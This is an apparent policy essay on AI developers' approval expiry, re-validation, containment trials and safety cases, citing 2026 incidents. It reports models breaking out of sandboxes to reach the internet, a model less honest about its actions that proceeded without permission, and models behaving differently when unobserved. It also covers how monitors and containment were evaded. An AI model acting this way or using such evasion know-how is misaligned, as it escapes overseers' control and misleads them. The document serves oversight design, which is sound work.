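- The officials who applied the exclusion to BP's plan prepared no spill analysis, since earlier reviews had already covered spills.

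An AI developer could renew every approval on time and still repeat each of these mistakes. It might rely on an old review by copying "200 attempts, all failed" into each new record, or ignore incidents at other companies, as MMS ignored the Mexican blowout.

The case is weaker evidence that a fresh review would have prevented the disaster. The Council on Environmental Quality did not judge whether MMS's analyses were adequate. A better study of oil spills would not necessarily have prevented the blowout, though it might have led MMS to demand better preparation for a spill.

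### A seven-year review that lasted until 2026

Later in 2010 the council advised agencies to review their exclusions at least every seven years. Legal Planet's *CEQ finalizes guidance for categorical exclusions* (2010) approved of the council's rejection of calls for "grandfathering", which would have spared existing exclusions from review. Seven years is far too long for AI, which changes much faster than drilling technology. At one doubling every four months, that period would contain 21 doublings.

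The advice also had no sunset clause, so an agency that missed its seven-year review could keep using the exclusion. The Department of the Interior planned to use the offshore exclusions on a more limited basis while it reviewed them. Yet on a page written after that review began, BOEM, one of MMS's successor bureaus, still described its existing exclusions as dating from the 1980s. Old exclusions can survive a review for good reasons, but a sunset clause would at least have made the bureau justify them again.

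In April 2026 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the 2010 guidance, explaining in *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act Guidance* (2026) that Congress had changed the law and that the council wanted to speed up permitting. Under the new guidance, agencies may find it necessary or desirable to revise exclusions "from time to time". Scarlett lists ambiguous wording and disuse among the possible reasons for revising or removing an exclusion, but doesn't mention an activity becoming more dangerous.

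The new guidance also lets an agency that has adopted another agency's exclusion keep using it after the original agency withdraws it, as long as the reasoning remains valid. AI teams presumably copy each other's set-ups too. A copied approval should expire no later than the original. Otherwise, a company could end one approved class while copies of it continue under other names.

### Why ethics boards dropped some yearly reviews

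US regulators decided that many scheduled reviews of low-risk research on people weren't worth the trouble. The Common Rule, which governs federally supported research with human subjects, used to require ethics boards to review most approved studies again at least once a year. Since January 2019, the revised rule has dropped this requirement for most minimal-risk studies and for studies with only data analysis left.

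The yearly reviews took up researchers' and boards' time but did little to protect participants, and regulators wanted boards to concentrate on riskier studies. Researchers still need approval before they change a study and have to report unexpected problems, so in effect the revised rule made these events, rather than a date, the trigger for oversight. A board can still insist on yearly reviews of a minimal-risk study but has to record why.

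Long approvals make sense when the risk stays about the same, as it does for a survey whose questions don't change from year to year. Some classes of AI experiment are similar, such as multiple-choice tests without tools, and a developer could reasonably approve them for long periods or with no expiry date. The security-puzzle class is different because the model being tested may be replaced by one that is better at escaping. Even so, the ethics boards' experience is a good argument against giving every class the same short approval period, because reviewers who spend their time renewing harmless classes have less time for the dangerous ones.

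### Review deadlines for AI developers

AI developers now have several review deadlines, though these apply to models and company policies, not to experiment classes. The most detailed are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU Code of Practice. A company that signs the code reports on the risks of each covered model and has to update the report at least every six months if the model is among its most capable on the market. It can skip the six-monthly update in any of three cases:

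- The model's abilities, tendencies, and access to tools and other resources have not changed since the last report.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk identified.

An update is due sooner if something materially undermines the argument that the risks are acceptable. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing time per task, and serious incidents or near misses involving the model or a similar one. A company that deliberately changes a model on the market has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Companies also run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by criteria such as time, training compute or stage of development.

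Parts of the code resemble the formula. The required safety margin must allow for ability gained after the assessment (roughly *m*) and ability the tests failed to bring out (roughly *e*). Companies must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. A company could use this forecast to set expiry dates for approvals, and it would probably be better than an industry-wide doubling time because it would reflect the company's own plans.

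OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to comply with the code and with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, before the Hugging Face intrusion. The company will assess the framework at least once every 12 months and publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

OpenAI's version of the six-monthly rule is looser than the code's. OpenAI promises only to decide every six months whether to update its report. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't "materially changed", whereas the code's exception also requires the model's tendencies and access to be unchanged. This difference could matter a lot, because the incidents of 2026 depended heavily on what models were inclined to do and what they had access to. OpenAI does list wider integration and serious incidents as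 separate reasons for an update, so it might still update its report after such a change.

| Commitment | What the company reviews | Regular interval |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Risk report on its most capable marketed models | 6 months, with exceptions |
| EU Code of Practice | Overall safety framework | 12 months |
| OpenAI, for California and the EU | Overall safety framework | 12 months |
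| Anthropic's scaling policy, version 3.4 | Report on the risks of its models | 3 to 6 months |

Six months is longer than the formula would usually allow for an inability-based class. With *e* = 2 and a 30-day review, a six-month period requires evidence covering models about seven times as capable as the tested one if capability doubles every four months, and about ten times as capable at METR's rate. Anthropic's three-month minimum is closer to the worked example.

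The bigger problem is that none of these deadlines would stop an experiment. A company that reported late might breach a commitment, but it could continue its training runs and agent tests. OpenAI also applies its framework's risk assessment mainly to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases. Most pre-approved experiments would therefore have no outside deadline, and the developer would have to set its own.

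### Rubber stamps, queues and rushes

Someone renewing the same class of experiments for the fourth time will be tempted to change the date and sign without reviewing it again. BP submitted its last permit application for the Macondo well on 15 April 2010, and the US Minerals Management Service approved it the same day, five days before the explosion. The application revised work already in progress, and a fast approval doesn't prove that the review was careless, but approving it the same day left little time to question anything.

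Without published approvals, outsiders can't measure how often renewals change a decision, but a developer could count how many of its renewals end in refusal or tighter terms. If 100 consecutive renewals pass unchanged, that could mean the approvals are sound or that nobody is reading them. The second line could test this by inserting a few records with evidence from an obsolete model and checking whether reviewers object.

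A more practical objection is that expiry dates can create queues for review. A company with 60 classes, each needing five days of a reviewer's time every quarter, would need about five reviewers if the work were spread evenly. It would need 30 if every approval expired at the end of the quarter and reviewers had two weeks to renew them. Staggering the expiry dates solves this, except when a new flagship model triggers reviews of most classes at once, as OpenAI found with its backlog of workloads in August.

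Expiry dates may disrupt safety research most, because tests of dangerous abilities often run with reduced safeguards and so should have the shortest approvals. When Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations in July, it temporarily lost a way of finding out what its models could do. A developer can limit the disruption by letting approved work continue on the old model, if there is no sign of trouble with it, while reviewers examine the new one. It can also review tests that inform safety decisions before others. Approvals for these tests should still expire, because the worst incidents of 2026 happened in this kind of test.

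Deadlines can also make both teams and reviewers rush. A team that expects tougher terms may launch as many runs as it can in the final week, so a total run cap should come with a monthly or weekly one. Reviewers who are short of time may approve something they have only half read. By law, MMS had at most 30 days to decide on an exploration plan, and the Council on Environmental Quality recommended that officials keep asking Congress to remove the limit. It also suggested starting the 30 days only when an application was complete, to ease the pressure under the existing law.

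AI developers could adopt that rule and count the review period from when the team has supplied all its evidence. If the review isn't finished by the expiry date, the experiments should stop. A short extension may be justified when stopping would do real damage, but on tighter terms, such as a tenth of the usual runs, live supervision and no new models. Otherwise teams will learn that submitting late gets them another month on the old terms.

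## Re-validating an experiment class on a new model

Suppose the invented company has added a model limit and an expiry date to its record. When Model B arrives in June, the launch software blocks it from the security-puzzle class, and the team keeps using Model A while reviewers assess whether the class would still be low-risk with Model B. The reviewers measure what Model B can do, check each assumption behind the approval against the results, and try the class with Model B under stricter containment. Then they renew the approval, narrow it or close the class.

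### What should start a review

A new model file is the easiest re-validation trigger to automate. Most others depend on someone measuring or noticing something, such as a score above the limit, an extra tool, an incident at another company, or an assumption that was never true.

The early developer policies that METR compared typically tie evaluations to stages in a model's life: during training, before deployment and after deployment. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework also called for tests of dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, according to a forum post, *openai preparedness framework*. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's illustration, that means testing roughly every four months.

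OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models that reach High capability, and also during development for models that reach Critical. If a model may have reached Critical, every approval for experiments on it should therefore be reopened. OpenAI took a similar step in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

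InfoCom reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have since proposed requiring all AI companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set level of capability. OpenAI favours measuring that level by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next words of a text, together with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity alone would be a poor trigger for re-validating the security-puzzle class, because training a model for persistence could make it much more dangerous in those experiments while barely changing its perplexity.

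Behaviour can also get worse in what looks like a small update. In September OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. The model was less honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A re-validation trigger based only on higher capability scores might have missed this.

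### What the tests can miss

The reviewers next measure Model B on the abilities that matter for the class, such as finding flaws in software, escaping containers, misleading monitors and working on one task for many hours. They also test how it tends to behave. OpenAI's tests caught the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, but several other evaluations in 2026 missed serious ones.

Some tests are too easy to measure further gains in capability. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. The invented puzzles could have the same problem. If Model B solves all 40, a much stronger Model C can't score any higher, so a trigger based on the score will never fire again.

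Tests can also be too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, it misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it had conflicting instructions about where to post its results, and it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox to post them on a public website.

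OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions during long runs, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Then it recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

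This re-validation was nearly complete, but only for everyday internal work. The safeguards OpenAI had built for that work evidently didn't protect its cyber tests. On 20 July, the day it published its account, OpenAI linked agents in those tests to the Hugging Face intrusion.

The audits that gave no warning of Mythos 5's misalignment did not include a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the systems were real and had no solution within the rules. Anthropic had never tested a model on such an exercise. It has since added one to its tests, and thinks that other gaps probably remain.

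A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would because it expects someone to be watching, or worse because it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic found hints of both. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers, and newer models took harmful actions in a simulation only after stating that it was a simulation.

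A model's judgement on a single screen of text may not predict what it will conclude many hours into a task, so reviewers can't rely on showing it some output and asking whether it looks real. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from its incident one at a time, the copies were much more likely to read them as evidence of a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

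OpenAI's September guidelines for training recommend tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In the security-puzzle class, ordinary runs are tests too, so it doesn't matter much if Model B knows it is in one. The bigger danger is that Model B will reach a real system and treat it as part of the exercise, as Anthropic's models did. Reviewers can test for this by including a convincing imitation of an outside company's system in the trial and checking whether Model B leaves it alone.

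### Checking each assumption

Once the reviewers have the measurements, they list every assumption that must be true for the class to be low-risk. Most of these assumptions don't appear in the approval record. The results below are invented.

| Assumption | Basis in March | Finding for Model B | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The container holds the model | Model A failed 200 escape attempts | Solves 34 of 40 puzzles and finds real flaws in similar software | Unsupported until a trial |
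| Every puzzle has a solution within the rules | Nobody checked | Four puzzles are broken | Repair or remove them |
| Runs can't influence one another | Nobody checked | Runs share a store of software packages | Give each run its own copy |
| Monitors would notice a breach | Supervisors watched every attempt | Automatic monitor misses 2 of 20 staged breaches | Improve the monitor and retest it |
| Logs are harmless | They described only planted flaws | One log describes a real flaw in the debugger | Restrict access and report the flaw |

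The broken puzzles and the shared store were already faults in March. A reviewer who checked only what had changed since then would have missed both, so the review has to cover the whole safety argument.

If the company approved the class because Model A was too weak to escape, it can't use that reason for Model B, given the first finding. Any new approval has to rely mainly on the container and the monitors, and the company needs better evidence that both work.

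### The trial is a risky experiment too

The reviewers can't tell whether the container will hold Model B without putting Model B in it, which is the experiment they're unsure about. They can partly avoid this problem by making an escape during the trial much less harmful than one during normal work.

Anthropic set out one way of doing this in August 2026, when it asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. It says it also follows them internally. Before an evaluation, the tester should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. The tester instructs the model to stop and report if it gets out. Staff supervise the test closely, and it runs without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. Because an evaluation may involve thousands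 of runs, Anthropic wants testers to probe the sandbox at length first.

The other practices deal with faults that contributed to the July incidents:

- The only outside connection should be to the model itself, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation.
- The tester should confirm that each task is solvable in principle.
- Every prompt should set out which targets and actions are in scope. Limits should take the form of instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no access may turn out to be false.
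- A monitor that knows the scope should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, end any run that goes outside it and alert a person.

If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the agreed scope. AISI's incident happened with open internet access, which now requires a specific justification.

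A second sandbox is much less useful if it runs on the same container software as the first, because a model that gets out of one can probably use the same flaw to get out of the other. The outer barrier should therefore be a different type. OpenAI combines sandboxes with virtual machines (simulated computers that separate the work from the real machine) and network barriers around the entire cluster.

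A developer can also test containment in smaller steps. OpenAI's guidelines recommend testing it with checkpoints from training runs, "subject to a safety analysis", the Indian Express reports. If each checkpoint is only slightly more capable than the last one that was successfully contained, each test is less risky. This wouldn't help much if an important skill appeared suddenly between two checkpoints.

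In August OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it carried out smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. For classes of training experiments, a short run of the new model is usually more informative than a long run of an older one, because models responded differently to the same insecure-code data. But misalignment can appear late in training, so a short run may miss it.

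### OpenAI's tests of its own containment

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes a very large containment trial. On 20 September, a model in training reached the live internet through a misconfiguration, and OpenAI paused its frontier training. It then had teams of agents, running on its models with the strongest hacking skills, attack its research systems to find other weaknesses.

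The agents worked on isolated copies of those systems and had access to code and configurations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. Their goals included reaching an outside server and passing information between environments that should have been separate. The work used hundreds of billions of tokens, equivalent to thousands of runs at AISI's 100-million-token cap and far more than the invented company's 200 attempts.

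OpenAI reported that the agents found no way onto the internet that was both easy to use and hidden from its monitors, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The agents did, however, find ways out of virtual machines and ways to communicate across barriers. They also found weaknesses that gave limited internet access in almost all of the few services OpenAI had kept connected for purposes such as logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The containment therefore passed only in combination with monitoring, and only after OpenAI had made repairs.

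A trial of a new model should include a staged breach during a live run, to check that the run ends. Replaying recorded activity lets a developer test its monitors without repeating a dangerous experiment, but it can't establish whether a live run would stop. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face incident through its new monitors, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. In a live run on 20 September, the monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The automatic stop then failed, and somebody had to cancel the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

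OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October and reserved substantial computing power for continuous containment tests. The agents found fewer flaws over time, but OpenAI expects future models to find flaws that are unknown today. A successful containment test therefore needs a stated limit on which models it covers, as an approval does.

The results come from OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has fully audited them. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but in October the groups said they hadn't verified the fixes.

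### How many clean runs are enough

If Model B completes *n* trial runs without an incident, the 95% upper bound on its incident rate is about 3/*n*. To derive this rule of thumb, suppose the runs are independent and each has a chance *p* of an incident. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. A common convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

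| Clean runs | Upper bound on the rate | Expected incidents in 5,000 runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 75 |
| 300 | 1% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 |
| 423,000 | 1 in 141,006 | 0.04 |

The rate in the last row, one in 141,006, is based on the number of runs Anthropic searched in July. To bound the rate below that, a developer would need about 423,000 clean runs. The shortest run in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly ten hours. At ten hours each, the clean runs would take about 480 years of running time. With 1,000 agents working at once, they would still take nearly six months, and the next model would probably arrive before the testing finished.

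A company needs about 3*N* runs without an incident before it can be 95% confident of expecting less than one incident in its next *N* runs. Repeating ordinary runs can't justify approving a class that will be run many times when a single incident would be serious, because the company would have to test the class three times as much as it intends to use it.

A company can get much further with the same number of runs by testing separately how often the model tries to escape and how often it succeeds. Suppose Model B makes no attempt in 300 ordinary runs and fails all 300 times when the testers tell it to escape. Each rate is then at most about 1%. If the two are independent, the chance of a spontaneous, successful escape is at most about 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Establishing this directly would take 30,000 clean runs. (The chance that both bounds hold is at least 90%, because each can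 fail 5% of the time.)

This shortcut works only if Model B tries as hard when told to escape as it would on its own initiative, and if its attempts aren't more common in environments where escape is easy. The second condition is doubtful, because an accidental internet connection makes an attempt both more tempting and more likely to succeed.

The 3/*n* rule assumes that monitors catch every incident and that the runs are independent. If monitors notice only half of all incidents, 300 apparently clean runs are consistent with an incident rate of up to about 2%. If the 300 runs cover only 40 puzzles and the danger lies in particular puzzles, such as one whose fictional target has a real company's name, the effective sample size is closer to 40, and the upper bound for a newly written puzzle is about 7.5%.

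A team can also pass by chance if it repeats the test enough times. If the true failure rate is 1%, a batch of 300 runs has about a 5% chance of showing no failures. A team that ran ten batches without fixing anything would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one clean batch. The second line should therefore see every batch, including those the team abandoned. If the team does fix a flaw, the count should restart at zero.

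The number of clean runs needed therefore depends on how much harm an incident would do. Three hundred may be plenty if a failure would only waste an afternoon. For the security-puzzle class, three hundred is a reasonable start, but most of the confidence has to come from barriers that would hold even if Model B misbehaved in every run.

### Renewing, narrowing or closing the class

The company renews the class if every assumption holds for Model B. It closes the class if an important assumption has failed and nobody can repair it with reasonable effort. Otherwise it can approve a narrower class. After the repairs in the table and a clean trial, it might allow Model B 500 runs a month, each lasting up to two hours, with live monitoring. This approval would expire at the end of August. Model A could continue on the existing terms. If the first 500 runs went well, the company could consider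 longer runs, which would need a new trial because they are different experiments.

Anthropic's restart after July had a similar range of outcomes. It had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments on pre-release models for several weeks while it built a classifier to detect and block attempts to probe or escape the environments. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand, and others until the classifier was improved.

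A model might learn in training to evade any monitor that blocks it, so Anthropic modified the version of the classifier used in training environments to avoid rewarding evasion. A developer that adds a monitor during re-validation should check it again after training, in case the model has learned to evade it.

OpenAI responded to the September breach mostly by tightening its restrictions on network access. Its models were already practising on stored copies of web pages, without live internet access, when one of them found a way out. OpenAI then added blocks in two independent layers and restricted the type of network query the model had used, so that such queries could reach only approved destinations, according to Diario TI. The company also decided not to resume training the model that had got out.

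### Anthropic's month-long re-certification

Re-validating one class is manageable, but a company may have to recheck nearly everything at once. Anthropic faced this with its training environments in the spring of 2026.

The company had been building tools to detect unwanted behavior during training since Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it noticed only late in training that the model tended to reward hack. By spring these tools had grown from a handful of classifiers into an automated review system, but the system could no longer keep up, partly because people still had to decide on each flagged environment.

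Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. Developers try hard to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its real reasoning, which would weaken any monitor that reads the chain of thought. Anthropic traced the mistake to several misconfigurations and, in the process, found other problems that had built up in messy code.

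During the month-long freeze that began in April, the quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the underlying software while owners tested and repaired their environments. The new specification included protections against training on the chain of thought. Anthropic re-certified each repaired environment before using it again.

Anthropic flagged noticeable faults in over 10% of the environments in its production mix, a mature and monitored system. At a similar rate, a company with 60 standing approvals that nobody had rechecked should probably expect to find several bad ones. The comparison is loose, because an environment is much smaller than an experiment class and stronger models were not the main cause of the faults.

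The real share of faulty environments was higher than the share Anthropic repaired, because the detection system missed some and human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 environments are faulty, and the system flags 90 of them along with 90 sound ones. Half the flags are false, so reviewers get used to dismissing them. If they wrongly dismiss a fifth of the correct flags, another 18 faulty environments go back into training, more than the 10 the system missed.

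Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and wants environment owners to help make the flags more accurate. Accuracy matters as much as strictness, because stricter criteria alone would create more work and perhaps more impatience. A developer could also require a second person to confirm each dismissal, and plant a few environments with known faults to measure how often reviewers approve them.

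Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented more severe incidents and that the remaining gaps contributed to the ones it had, though neither claim is easy to test. The broader security effort that began that April also left a large gap by missing evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It had spent a month re-certifying its training environments, but the worst known failures then happened in evaluations. A company planning a mass review should start with a complete list of its experiments, including those that contractors run.

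### Safety cases

Test results and repaired environments don't by themselves explain why a class is safe. A safety case is meant to do that. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe it as an organised, evidence-based argument that a particular use of a system carries acceptably little risk. It starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and has four parts, which the invented company could fill in for Model B as follows:

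- The objective is less than one escape in 10,000 runs.
- The argument is that Model B rarely tries to escape, that the container would stop it, and that monitors would end the run if the container failed.
- The evidence includes the trial runs, the staged breaches and the inspection of the container.
- The scope is one checkpoint with listed tools, in runs of up to two hours.

Buhl and colleagues sketch an example safety case for a released model. The case includes a buffer for a year of expected improvement in prompts and supporting software, plus a limited amount of extra training. Once that buffer is used up, the developer has to prepare a new case.

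In their example, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more reaches one in ten million per year. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming from experience that the risk is below this threshold would take 30 million years without such an event. The developer therefore has to rely mostly on the argument and defend each step of it.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because unexpected complexity emerges at each new level of capability. OpenAI's September guidelines cover training data and scorers, containment and monitoring. According to 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, after the training team writes its case, another person looks for holes in it, independently estimates the risk and writes a dissent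 report. The training team has to respond before senior leaders review the case.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they would not have covered the cyber evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident. But by late October, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of how it decides whether frontier evaluations, as well as training, can proceed. thezvi doubts that the plan would be enough but thinks it would greatly improve on current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out.

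Specialists in older safety-critical industries are more critical of how AI researchers use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that AI developers test a finished system, find nothing wrong and then argue that it is safe. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and its tests are only one part of the evidence. Without a history of such decisions, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic document used to approve a decision already made.

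Their criticism applies to the invented record, whose evidence consists of failed escape attempts. A better case would explain how the engineers built the container, why they chose each barrier and what they removed to make escape harder. The comparison with aircraft is limited, though, because engineers understand why an engine part holds, whereas nobody can design a model's abilities in the same detail. Developers will therefore have to rely on testing more than they would like.

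Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks writing safety cases harms developers' judgement and that they should concentrate on gathering evidence. He has a point, since someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will be tempted to overlook signs that it isn't. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is itself a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development.

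OpenAI's dissent report could reduce this temptation. It resembles a "risk case", an argument that a system is dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggested reviewing a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues are wary of the idea and note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A dissent report still seems worth having if its writer doesn't depend on the training team for promotion and has enough time to run tests.

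Outside reviewers could be more independent still. The assessors OpenAI appointed in November are meant to complement its safety cases, and thezvi reports that Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine claims such as "training did not incentivize subversion". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, argues that the assessors' access is too narrow. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. Employees are often the people who know which assumption in a written argument is false. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

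Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that critics say safety cases create false assurance, and that there is little empirical evidence of how well they work, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. The risk of false assurance grows if the document isn't updated as the system changes. A dynamic safety case is meant to prevent this by linking each claim to measurements that the developer keeps up to date. When a measurement changes, the developer can see which claims depend on it and review those first.

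Under a similar rule in OpenAI's guidelines, the company should have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if a new finding, such as a security flaw, might invalidate a safety case. At the invented company, the claim that the container holds Model B could depend on a weekly escape test and on the exact version of the container software. If the test failed or an engineer updated the software, the launch system would block new puzzle runs until somebody rechecked the claim.

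## Who can withdraw an approval, and how work stops and restarts

The launch software at the invented company can keep Model B out of the security-puzzle class because the approval lists only Model A. But software can't settle every case. If a Model A agent starts leaving notes for other agents, people have to decide whether to suspend the class and, later, whether the work may restart. OpenAI's on-call staff faced roughly the first of these decisions on 27 June 2026 and let the test continue.

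### Seven possible holders of the power

The table compares seven groups that could have the power to suspend an approval. The speeds are rough estimates for a large developer.

| Holder | What it knows | How fast it can act | What pulls it towards continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research team | The experiment in detail, including oddities that no monitor flags | Minutes | Its own results and deadlines |
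| On-call responders | Alerts and logs, but often not the purpose of the run | Minutes, at any hour | Fear of stopping expensive work over a false alarm |
| Second line | The terms of the approval and the evidence behind it | Hours | Pressure not to hold up colleagues |
| Safety committee | Test results across many models | Days, or hours with an urgent procedure | Members may lead the teams whose work would stop |
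| Executives | Company plans, and whatever staff tell them | Hours, once informed | Revenue, rivals and investors |
| Board | What executives and committees report | Days to weeks | Dependence on executives for information |
| Outside bodies | Their own tests, and incidents at several companies | Minutes for their own tests, weeks for anyone else's | Dependence on the developer for access or income |

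The people closest to an experiment know the most about it, but they also have the most to lose if it stops. Giving senior people the power to withdraw approval solves that problem, but they may never hear about the warning signs. An internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet in late May, yet the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board. If those leaders had been the only people able to suspend the tests, they would have had no reason to do so.

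Responders act quickly and are awake at night, but they have to judge an experiment they didn't design. Their incentives are also lopsided, because people notice when they stop a valuable run for no good reason but not when they sensibly let one continue.

The second line is the natural compromise if it is independent, but that independence may be getting harder to maintain at OpenAI. Goryachev (2026), in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*, relays a Financial Times report that the company folded its Preparedness team into other groups as it prepared to go public. The team had tested whether models could aid biological or cyber attacks. A blog post about a newspaper article is thin evidence, but it is consistent with an earlier account. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that a spokesperson said in April 2025 that several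 teams already shared the preparedness work. Risk staff who sit inside research groups probably learn about problems sooner, but they have more trouble telling the head of the group to stop.

Executives can stop anything, and they feel the commercial cost most directly. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in September 2026 that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui notes that competitors may find it difficult to agree. At about the same time, Astra was using so much computing power that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. An executive in that position has customers waiting for the machines that a cautious restart would occupy.

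A board is less exposed to these pressures, but it also knows less about the work. OpenAI's board has a four-person safety panel led by Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, and Fortune (2025) reports that the panel can halt the release of a system it finds unsafe. That power is meaningful for a handful of releases a year, but four part-time overseers can't follow thousands of experiments.

Outside testers can stop their own work quickly, as AISI did when it ended all its runs within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers. They can't stop the developer's work. When Irregular found on 29 July that OpenAI's models had reached the internet from its test environment, it notified OpenAI, and any further action inside the company was up to OpenAI.

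### Letting many people suspend and few reinstate

No single holder of the power to withdraw an approval is adequate, so a developer could let any of several holders suspend a class of experiments but allow only a much smaller group to reinstate it. A simple calculation shows why this is attractive.

Suppose ten people can each see part of a dangerous run, and each has a 30% chance of recognising the danger, independently of the others. If any one of them can suspend the class, the chance of a suspension is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. If only one named person can suspend it, the chance is 30%. If a majority of the ten must agree, the chance is about 5%.

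For restarts, the same arithmetic favors requiring more than one person to agree. Suppose each of the ten, judging independently, has a 20% chance of mistaking a still-dangerous class for a safe one. If any of them can restart it, the chance that somebody does is 89%. If two named people must both agree, the chance is 4%.

In practice, people's judgements aren't independent. Ten engineers who all believe the sandbox is secure tend to make the same mistake, so the true advantage is smaller than the gap between 97% and 30%. Some advantage remains because people in different jobs see different things.

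The objection to letting many people suspend a class is that it will produce many false alarms. If each of the ten wrongly suspends a sound class in 1% of weeks, the class will have at least one false suspension in nearly 10% of weeks, or about five a year. A company with 60 classes would have about 300 a year, more than one every working day. If each suspension lasts two hours, a class loses ten hours a year, which is tolerable. If each lasts a week because it has to wait for a committee, the class is closed for over a month a year, and staff will learn not to raise their doubts.

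Some false alarms are worth having. Stopping makes sense when the probability of real danger, multiplied by the cost of the harm, exceeds the cost of the stop:

*p* × *H* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*

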